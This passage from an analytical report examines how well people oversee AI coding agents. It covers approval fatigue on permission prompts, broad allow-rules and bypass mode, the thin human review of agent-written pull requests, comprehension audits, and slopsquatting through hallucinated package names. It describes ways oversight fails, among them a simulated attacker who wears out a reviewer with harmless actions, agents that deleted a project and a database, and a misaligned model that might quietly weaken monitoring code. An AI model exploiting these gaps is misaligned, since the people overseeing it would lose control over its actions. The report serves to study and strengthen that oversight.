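Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time. After 50 or more prompts, only about 5% refused it, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Real users refuse almost 5% of ordinary prompts, so by then the testers may hardly have been telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

The decline looks like approval fatigue, but part of it may have another cause. The later figure includes only sessions with more than 50 prompts, and people who get through that many may have clicked fast from the start. Wauters partly avoided this problem by grouping players by how many commands they completed. Within each group, players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end. But Wauters suggests that players may have been rushing to fit in a few more commands before time ran out.

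People's accounts of their own habits point in the same direction. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was nearly as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that developers who are careful with code or aware of the risks are not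 similarly careful with permission prompts.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, draws a striking conclusion from fatigue: past a certain point, asking a person about more actions makes a system less safe. The paper contains no measurement of fatigue in people. Turan assumed a formula for it and ran a simulation:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))

Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per review to a minimum of 20%. The test used 125 coding-agent actions that Turan had labelled himself, many of them deliberately difficult. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and the reviewer saw only those above a threshold. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the 64% of actions with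 the highest risk scores.

The paper also simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer out. Under a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. Under a policy that sent 26%, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions before the chance rose above zero.

Turan states that these results follow from the assumed formula and that a study with real reviewers would have to test them. The tester study offers a rough check, and its results count against the formula. Turan's simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and 20% when exhausted, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% when fresh.

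The main conclusion may still hold. Suppose people catch 17% of dangerous commands when they see few prompts and 5% when they see many. Asking about every command would then catch 5% of the dangerous ones, while asking only about commands that a filter selects would catch 17% of the dangerous ones it selects. Selective review is therefore better if the filter selects at least 30% of dangerous commands, which is a low threshold. This assumes that the number of prompts caused the whole decline. People would still catch at most about one in six dangerous commands, so most of the benefit would have to come from the filter blocking commands itself.

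Yan's results raise doubts about how much reducing the number of prompts would help. One group answered all 18 prompts, while another answered only 10 because a model handled the other actions. The group with fewer prompts approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the other group's 40.3%. A session of about 11 minutes is probably too short for much fatigue, but the result suggests that people don't automatically read prompts more closely when there are fewer of them.

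The content of the prompt seems to matter more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and uninformative approval prompts played a part in 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but its effect depends on the script's contents. In Wauters's game, the threat players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, a harmless-looking shortcut that sent data to an outside server. The history just above the prompt showed what the shortcut would do, but 64.7% of players approved it.

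Hossain and colleagues had more success by changing the prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of harmful requests. They approved 32.5% when the prompt added the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. When it also explained the combined effect of those steps, they approved 24.2%, though with 20 people per version this last improvement could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. At sixty prompts a day, that adds 17 minutes of reading, and many users already find the short prompts tiresome enough to switch them off.

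## Standing permissions given to coding agents

Claude Code users can easily switch off permission prompts. They can click "don't ask again" on a prompt, write an allow-rule that names a kind of command the agent may run without asking, or start a session in bypass mode, which skips the permission checks altogether. Each of these standing permissions moves actions from the agent's reachable capabilities into its contextual ones, because the agent no longer needs anyone's approval. The acceptance rate for those actions in the bookkeeping formula becomes 100%, so any protection has to come from other safeguards or from someone catching mistakes afterwards.

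### More auto-approval, more interruptions

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how Claude Code users change their habits with experience. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, in which the user approves no actions by hand. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

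One explanation is that people come to trust the agent after seeing it succeed hundreds of times, and stop checking. Another is that they supervise differently, watching the work as it happens instead of approving each step. Anthropic leans towards the second explanation because of the interruptions. Both can be true, since someone can trust an agent more and still monitor it.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of monitoring than it appears. Users who have switched off approval prompts can refuse an action only by interrupting, so some of the increase may be refusals they would once have made at a prompt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And the averages don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. A better test would measure how often users at each level of experience interrupt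 auto-approved sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same data, saying that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

Experienced users seem to supervise their agents, but mostly to keep the work on track. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause and found that users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

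Watching an agent is also too slow to prevent some kinds of harm. Interrupting it can't undo a command that has already finished, and the PocketOS database and its backups were gone in nine seconds.

The rise from 20% to 40% probably overstates how much any one person changes. Anthropic included only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published in mid-February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have liked auto-approval from the start. New users also had to approve every action by default, so some of the increase may come from people gradually finding the setting. The 40% still matters because heavy users account for a large share of the work agents do.

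### A rule for Python allows almost anything

In the August 2026 article on auto mode, Anthropic reported what users had put in their settings by June.

| Standing permission | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who had written an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| – with a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| – with a rule for an interpreter, such as Python | another 43% |
| Users who had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
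| Interactive sessions that began in bypass mode | 25% |

The 5% and 43% appear to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who had written an allow-rule had written one that Anthropic considers equivalent to allowing everything. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

An allow-rule compares the text of a command with a pattern, so `Bash(python:*)` matches any command that begins with `python`. Python is an interpreter, which runs whatever code it is given. The command `python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/ana')"` matches the rule and deletes everything in Ana's home folder. The agent could also write the same code into a file and run `python tidy.py`, a command that doesn't show what the code does. Even if Ana has told Claude Code to ask before every use of `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, Python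 can delete files without it. The only remaining limits are what Ana's own account can do and any sandbox, a restricted workspace that blocks access to the rest of the machine.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 52 of its 290 reports, part of the cause was a filter that judged a command by its text rather than its effect.

Most people who write a Python rule presumably want to stop answering a prompt every time the agent runs their tests, but the rule permits far more than they intend. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 23.4% of practitioners said they would never give an agent permission to delete, but any of them who had a Python rule had already given it, because Python code can delete files.

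The other two figures need more caution. The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" and people who never see a prompt. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a small group of users could account for all of it. For example, if a tenth of users each ran 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and everyone else each ran ten, all with prompts, a quarter of sessions would begin in bypass mode.

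People who set rules before seeing any prompts choose very differently. Yan had 35 people from outside the software industry write standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Claude Code's users are different people doing different work, but they also wrote their rules after answering prompts, which suggests that many standing permissions are a reaction to constant questions rather than a considered judgment that the agent is safe.

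Choosing "ask" did not protect Yan's participants much. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions nobody had requested, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and answered every prompt. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in the rule-setting group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Perhaps people relaxed because they thought their rules already protected them. Assignment to the two groups wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rule-setting group alone.

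### How the new default changes the measurements

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated review as a preview on March 24, and all users could choose it from July 10. Automated review became the default on August 14, except for people who had already set their own default. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its Claude apps.

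In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let commands skip the classifier. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the user switches to another mode. Claude Code returns control to the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress.

This should reduce the danger of a careless Python rule, but it makes the telemetry harder to interpret. Before August, users had to change the default to run the agent without prompts, so doing so was some evidence of how much they trusted it. Now the agent runs that way by default, and the share of sessions without manual approval will rise sharply even if nobody's trust has changed. Switching back to manual approval is now better evidence of a user's trust than running without prompts.

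The acceptance rate will also change meaning. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, ten of them suspicious. Under manual approval, a user approves 965 of the 990 ordinary commands and five of the suspicious ones, for an overall rate of 97%. In auto mode, a classifier handles the ordinary commands and the user sees only the ten suspicious ones. If she again approves five, her acceptance rate is 50%, which makes her look much more careful even though her behavior hasn't changed. Rates from before and after the change therefore shouldn't be plotted as one trend. A better measure would be how often people overrule the classifier.

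Researchers outside the company have one other source, the configuration files in public code repositories. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that these files sometimes record which actions an agent may take on its own. Researchers could use them to compare projects that give agents a lot of freedom with projects that supervise them closely. The comparison would miss private settings and sessions started in bypass mode, and since August it would also count broad rules that auto mode ignores.

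### What developers say they do

Wu and colleagues recruited developers for their survey in August and September 2026 through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. Of the 380 they excluded, 251 took less than 13 minutes on a questionnaire designed to take 20 to 30, and most of the others failed checks for duplicates, bots or inattention.

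Strict screening was sensible because low-quality submissions were so common. But it may also have removed some real developers who rush through questionnaires and may rush through permission prompts as well. The sample was not meant to represent all developers, and 64% of those who gave a country lived in the United States.

Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If these habits were unrelated, 81% of developers would often approve at least one type this way even if the rate for every type were only 21%. The actual figure is lower because developers who often approve one type without close review tend to do the same for others.

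The gap between careful code reviewers (61%) and everyone else (67%) could be due to chance. One reason for the similarity may be that code stays on the screen and a developer can return to it, while a prompt interrupts other work and concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Less reassuringly, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types.

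The higher share among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem (70% against 43%) doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. People who use agents heavily have more chances both to hear about problems and to get tired of prompts. Adjusting for use reduced the odds ratio only from 3.0 to 2.8, but the researchers measured use by how often and how long each person had worked with agents, not by how many prompts they faced in a day. The cause could also run the other way, because a developer who approves things without reading them is more likely to have had an incident of their own. The group that knew of no problems was also small, with only 46 people.

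A test of whether warnings help would have to give them to some developers and not to others. In Skitka's experiment, which came closer to this design, students who learned about automation errors followed about a third fewer wrong instructions.

Wu and colleagues also asked developers how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Who the developer is therefore predicts an agent's freedom much better than whether the agent is writing tests or working on security. The task may still matter, because the remaining 70.3% includes differences in how individual developers treat particular activities, along with measurement error.

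This spread between people makes a single average acceptance rate less useful. If fifty developers can all reach the same database, the most permissive of them largely determines how well their approvals protect it.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who granted more autonomy used more safeguards, in any of the 110 combinations of activity and safeguard they tested. Such a pattern might be expected if experienced users were replacing approval with other kinds of oversight. In 48 of 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy reviewed approvals less closely. Of the developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, but only 20% logged or audited its actions.

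*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, reported a similar mixture among practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One of the study's 18 interviewees said they "stopped caring" after seeing enough similar requests.

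The study argues that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a stable preference. An agent that learned from approval records which actions its user was happy with would treat approvals given out of fatigue or haste as new standing permissions.

### Damage in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines what happens when a standing permission goes wrong, which the settings data and surveys don't show, but it covers only damage to files. It collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a flaw without showing any harm.

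Failures of user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31 there was an approval prompt but it didn't show what the command would do (some reports had both problems). One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The permission was still in place after the task it was meant for, which is a risk with any standing permission.

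The 80 auto-approved cases are 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode. The two figures aren't comparable, so their similarity doesn't show that bypass mode is no more dangerous than manual approval. The reports cover 13 tools over two years, many describe flaws rather than accidents, and people who lose files don't always mention their settings. Nobody knows the total number of sessions from which the reports came, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

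They are more useful for the last factor in the formula, the share of harm not caught or undone in time. Among cases where the extent of recovery was known, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved permanent loss. The true share of permanent losses is probably lower, since people rarely post publicly about files they restored quickly. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. Because people often notice quickly but still can't recover their data, monitoring alone may not be enough.

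### Would clearer prompts help?

One could object that all this evidence is about bad prompts, not trust. A person who can't tell what a command will do has no basis for refusing it, and has to approve it or stop working. On this view, people would check commands properly if the prompts were readable.

There is good evidence that people oversee agents less well when they can't easily see what the agents are doing. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people correctly answered 57.1% of questions about what was happening when they saw a short description, and 81.7% when the prompt explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. The explanation also reduced approvals of harmful requests by more than half. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, less often approved four of the most sensitive types of action without scrutiny.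 People may be more willing to check an agent's work when they have something concrete to inspect.

Unclear prompts are only part of the explanation. Even with the clearest prompt, participants approved about a quarter of harmful requests. Yan's prompts used plain language and stated the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who answered every prompt still approved 32% of the actions nobody had asked for, excluding the popular call to the airport. About a third let the agent read their private messages, and the same number let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands, even though those commands were chosen because they were clearly dangerous.

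Better wording can't help someone who never sees a prompt, and auto-approval contributed to more of the file-damage reports than uninformative prompts did. Clearer prompts might still prevent some standing permissions, though they won't revoke those already granted. A person who gets dozens of unreadable questions a day has good reason to stop reading them and then switch them off.

People may approve an action because they trust the agent or because they can't understand the question. The reason makes little difference when measuring how much the agent can do through people, since the action goes ahead either way, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. The experiments suggest that readable prompts are worth having but that a substantial problem would remain.

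### Does using agents make people worse at checking them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more pessimistic in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that good oversight takes attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing and enough skill to recognise a mistake. Agents produce plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for approval while the user is trying to get something else done. The paper also warns that "oversight degrades the overseer", because users get less practice as the agent takes over the work and so become less able to catch the rare serious error.

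Standing permissions add a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version of an agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and simple plans that tired people accept without thinking. This could happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval stops being a reliable sign that someone checked the work.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, and they recommend some, such as letting people review a batch of related changes together, but they say tools are not enough. An explanation only helps someone who has the attention and skill to assess it, and a fluent explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. No interface can give a reviewer knowledge she doesn't have, or make her alert at the end of a long session. They therefore want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers and have people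 regularly do the work without AI.

The argument is plausible, but some parts have stronger evidence than others. The tester study suggests that attention falls within a session. The claim that months of using agents erode people's ability to supervise them is based mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and it hasn't been tested against any of the usage data. The training loop is a hypothesis. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more is some evidence against a general decline, although people could become better at steering an agent while becoming worse at spotting a dangerous command.

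Auto mode removes most of the routine questions that tire people, which Mitchell and colleagues would want, but it also gives users less practice at answering the few that remain.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output to see whether staff catch them. An employer could also plant canaries in permission prompts, showing a dangerous request while keeping the real command harmless, as in Anthropic's experiment. This would measure how often developers approve dangerous requests on their own projects, which neither telemetry nor surveys can do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting canaries is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could easily end up using the results to judge its employees' performance.

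## Code and software packages accepted without a human reading them

A permission prompt usually concerns one action on one machine. Code an agent writes can have much wider effects, because once it is added to a shared project, it runs for everyone who uses that project, sometimes for years.

On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, an agent makes its changes on a branch, a separate copy of the project, and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the main version. Automated tests run on the proposal. People and AI reviewers may comment on it, and a person may formally approve it or ask for changes. Someone with the necessary rights then merges or closes the request. After a merge, the team builds a new version and puts it on its servers or publishes it for others to install.

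A person could stop a bad change at several points. The developer who set the task can read the code before the pull request is opened, a reviewer can object, a maintainer can refuse to merge, and whoever handles releases can hold back the new version. After release, the team can return to the previous version, although that won't retrieve leaked data. But none of these steps requires anyone to read the code. Many projects let the person who opened a pull request merge it, and some merge automatically when the tests pass. Even when a project requires a second person's approval, that person can approve the change without reading it.

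AI reviewers mostly comment and leave the decision to others. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests with review comments. Only AI tools had commented on 281 of them, and the tools had not formally approved or requested changes to any of these. About 45% of the 281 were merged, compared with 68% of similar requests that only humans had commented on. So code isn't automatically merged just because no human commented on it. Chowdhury and Ferdous attribute the difference to unhelpful AI comments, but people may also leave the requests they care least about to the AI tools.

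### How often a person takes part

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests that AI agents opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review, and AI tools alone had reviewed another 7,625. A human took part in reviewing the remaining 5,350 (15.9%).

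It would be easy to conclude that people wave through five changes out of six because a machine wrote them. But Duma and colleagues also compared agent-written and human-written requests within the same repositories, and there the difference almost disappears. The percentages below come from the paper's counts. (Its text says that people and AI tools both took part in 40.34% of the reviews in the full sample, but the counts give 31.1%.)

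| Same repositories | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A human took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The low overall figure comes from the other repositories, where agents opened 23,980 requests and a human took part in reviewing only 10.2% of them. Those projects may be less strict about all code, including code written by people. The 16% figure is therefore useful for estimating how much agent-written code receives visible human review, but the comparison of 30% with 31% is better evidence on whether people review code less because an AI wrote it.

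People may take part equally often in reviewing agent-written and human-written requests but do different things. In the shared repositories, 26% of human comments on agent-written requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written requests. Excluding these instructions and messages to other automated tools, people made 0.43 comments per agent-written request and 0.74 per human-written one, or about 40% fewer. This is hard to reconcile with *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) in which 61% of practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-written changes. However, comment counts are a crude measure of how closely people read the code. Someone who instructs an agent may have read it closely, and the remaining comments include "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), which a person can write without reading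 it.

The 61.4% also includes requests that nobody merged, so it is not the share of agent-written code that entered a project unread. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed agent requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, of which 4,274 (39%) were not merged. People refuse only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so agents seem to have a harder time getting code merged than getting commands approved. But some of the unmerged requests may have been duplicates or no longer needed, and closing a request for those reasons is little evidence of how carefully anyone read it.

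The opposite problem is that a maintainer can study a change for an hour and merge it without comment, which leaves no record of the review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* classifies 9,799 of its 11,048 requests, or 89%, as human-reviewed, although it draws on the same collection of pull requests as Duma and colleagues. Its projects are more popular, which may explain part of the gap between 16% and 89%, but the two studies probably also define review differently.

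### More requests reviewed, fewer comments per line

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked 2,860 repositories over time and counted only merged pull requests. In May 2025, 34% of the repositories that merged agent-written requests had no human review on any of them. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 13%. Across all the repositories, the share of merged agent-written requests with no human review fell from over half to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written requests.

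The simplest explanation is that projects tried merging agents' code unchecked and then became more careful. But the set of projects using agents also changed over those months, and later adopters may have had stricter rules from the start. The labels are also imperfect because Agarwal and colleagues recognised agents by traces such as account and branch names, so code that a developer generated privately and submitted under their own name may count as human-written.

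Whether agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code depends on whether the agent counts as its author. Averaged across projects, the person who gave the agent its task was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of merged agent requests, and other people took part in 25.4%. For human-written requests, someone other than the author took part in 48.0%. If the agent is the author, the person who gave it the task is an independent reviewer, which brings the share of agent requests with independent review to 65.5%. If the agent is only a tool, that person is checking their own work, and the share is 25.4%, about half the rate for human-written requests.

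A person who has an agent write code seems well placed to catch the agent's slips, since they didn't write the code and can read it with fresh eyes. But they are poorly placed to notice a mistake in their own instructions, and they also want the task finished.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during seven months of 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the share ending in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, although the last month of that comparison rests on only 207 reviews.

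Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. They argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more requests but inspect them as closely as before. This argument is weak because someone with good evidence that an agent's code has improved has less reason to inspect it closely, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The study did not directly measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so better agents could account for much of the change.

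Evidence from AI developers' public code also suggests that people are reviewing a smaller share of changes. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared early 2024 with the nine months to June 2026 in 2,135 repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. In the later period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of merged requests in which they found no trace of AI use, about the same as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for requests with traces of AI use, but the gap disappeared when they weighted projects by their number of contributors.

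Comments fell much more than coverage did. In early 2024, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand changed lines in the requests they reviewed. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 46% of its early 2024 level for requests without traces of AI and 36% for requests with them.

Reviewers may be doing as much work as before. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as many lines per quarter in spring 2026 as in early 2024. If comments per line fell to between 36% and 46% of their earlier level, each contributor's code would receive between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments as it did then. This suggests that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over nearly three times as much code, but the estimate is rough because the 2.83 figure comes from 337 regular contributors and the comment rates cover many more people. Some of the drop in comments per line may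 be harmless, since the line counts include automatically generated files, which need little comment.

Review coverage did fall for one group, the 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 requests in one of the quarters studied. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged requests in early 2024 and less than 30% by the end of the study period. The accounts' share of all merged requests grew from 4.7% to 15.2%, so their unreviewed requests grew from about 2% of everything merged to about 10%. Bodkin and colleagues selected the accounts only by volume, so they can't say how much of this code an AI wrote, but one would expect heavily automated work to appear in accounts like these.

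Agarwal's and Bodkin's results are compatible because they measure different things. A project can go from reviewing half of its agents' pull requests to reviewing nearly all of them while each review becomes more superficial. Agarwal and colleagues found signs of this in their data, where 50% of agent requests had no review comments, compared with 38% of human ones. The timing also differs because Yu's data end in mid-2025, when the fall in unreviewed merges had barely begun.

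None of these studies planted faults in the code, so they can't show how often reviewers would catch one. A project that reviews 88% of its agents' requests could still accept nearly every well-hidden defect.

### Code that builds AI systems

A mistake in unread code may break a small company's website, but in an AI company's training code it can affect a model that millions of people use. Bodkin and colleagues point out that such a flaw may be impossible to detect in the finished model, and that removing it means training the model again. AI companies also write the software that tests models for dangerous behaviour and monitors agents at work. A misaligned model that quietly weakened this software could make problems in its successors harder to find.

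AI already writes most of the code at some companies. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. Bodkin and colleagues cite 80% for OpenAI and 75% of new code for Google, whose engineers approve it. These percentages depend on what each company counts. For instance, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* discusses whether to count throwaway scripts. A high percentage also doesn't mean that nobody reads the code.

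In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers spent the same time on review as before, each line would get an eighth as much review time. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company racing its competitors then has a strong incentive to read less of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

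One response is to have AI read the code. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real improvement, because the company's existing checks had missed these bugs. But a Claude reviewer may share blind spots with the Claude that wrote the code. In Anthropic's tester study, even a person and an AI classifier tended to miss the same dangerous commands, and two similar models may overlap more.

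### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Bodkin and colleagues propose a different check, the comprehension audit. An independent auditor chooses a recent piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training process, and calls in the people responsible at short notice. For up to about ninety minutes, they must explain how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail, without using AI to produce the answers. At least one of them must understand each important part. If they fail, the company pauses that work and any release that depends on it until they can show they understand it.

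The paper gives an invented example of what such an audit might find. A team's lead describes its experiment software well and says that the ranking leaves out runs that end early. A colleague reads the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores of those runs with the median, so an unfinished run could beat a completed one. Although someone had reviewed every pull request on time, nobody on the team knew how this part worked.

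The paper also works out how many audits a company would need. If a fraction f of its projects would fail and auditors pick n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one in twenty would fail, 17 audits give a 58% chance, and the company would need 90 to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but often miss a few badly understood projects, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as a team whose output triples while the number of comments on its code falls.

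Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That would be a small expense for a large AI company, but it may be hard to find auditors who know enough about the work and don't depend on the company for income.

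They also expect the prospect of an audit to make staff more careful, and cite Mosier and Skitka's work with pilots as evidence. That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because making those pilots accountable had no significant effect. An audit that can halt a release might work better.

Even a successful audit would measure only how well people understand a program, and those who can explain it well may still miss one altered line. Planting harmless faults in real pull requests would directly test whether reviewers catch them, and the results would help auditors decide which teams to question.

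### Packages that a model made up

Code also enters a project through packages, which developers install by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. One command can bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the team has read, and some packages run code as soon as they are installed. A reviewer may see only a new name in a list of packages. However, agents may use this route less than one would expect. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite a study by Twist that found agents often import packages but rarely add new ones to a project.

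Language models sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist, because a made-up name can look as plausible as a real one. Usually the installation fails and the user loses a little time. But an attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register one and fill the package with malicious code. The next person who follows the model's advice will then install it. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

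In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models produce 576,000 code samples to measure how often the models invented package names. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. The researchers then took prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came up every time, so an attacker could find promising names by asking a model repeatedly.

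Those rates come from models that are now old and should not be applied to current ones. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) found that models with higher scores on a coding test tended to invent fewer packages. Coding agents can also see that an installation has failed and look for the right name. But this doesn't help once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the installation then succeeds.

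Users can also introduce false names. In *Library Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Twist and colleagues prompted models with the names of libraries that don't exist, and the models accepted the false name in up to 99% of tasks. A developer who half-remembers a name may therefore get code that looks like it works and take it as confirmation that the name is right.

AI models had repeatedly suggested installing `huggingface-cli`, a package that did not exist. To test whether anyone would install it, Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security registered an empty package under that name. He reported in March 2024 that it had been downloaded more than 30,000 times within three months. He also found the installation command in the public instructions for an Alibaba research project.

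The 30,000 downloads overstate how many people trusted a chatbot, because security scanners and sites that copy the registry download new packages automatically. Lanyado registered a second package with a nonsense name to gauge this background traffic, but that can't correct for every kind of repeated download. Many companies rebuild their software on a fresh machine after each change and download its packages again each time. A single project that does this 50 times a day would produce 4,500 downloads in 90 days, so seven such projects, each with one decision to install the package, could account for the whole total.

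Some of the people who chose the package may never have asked a model. The real Hugging Face tool had a command called `huggingface-cli`, so a person could easily have assumed that its package had the same name. Others could have copied the install command from instructions like Alibaba's. That is still default trust, but in a document other people wrote, and one unchecked suggestion can spread this way to readers who never used the AI.

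A case from January 2026 involved even less human judgment. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido found instructions for coding agents to run `react-codeshift`, an npm package that did not exist. Copies of the instructions had spread to 237 repositories, and Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could. The instructions used `npx`, a command that can download a package and run it in one step. An agent with standing permission to use `npx` could do this without anyone seeing the package's name. In that case, nobody would have accepted that particular package, and a download would be evidence of what the agent could access.

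Even if download counts showed exactly how many people installed `huggingface-cli`, they wouldn't give an acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many times models recommended it. An experiment could count both recommendations and installs by giving developers a programming task and an assistant that recommends a harmless decoy package, then recording how many check the package before they install it.

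## Accounts, passwords and payments entrusted to personal agents

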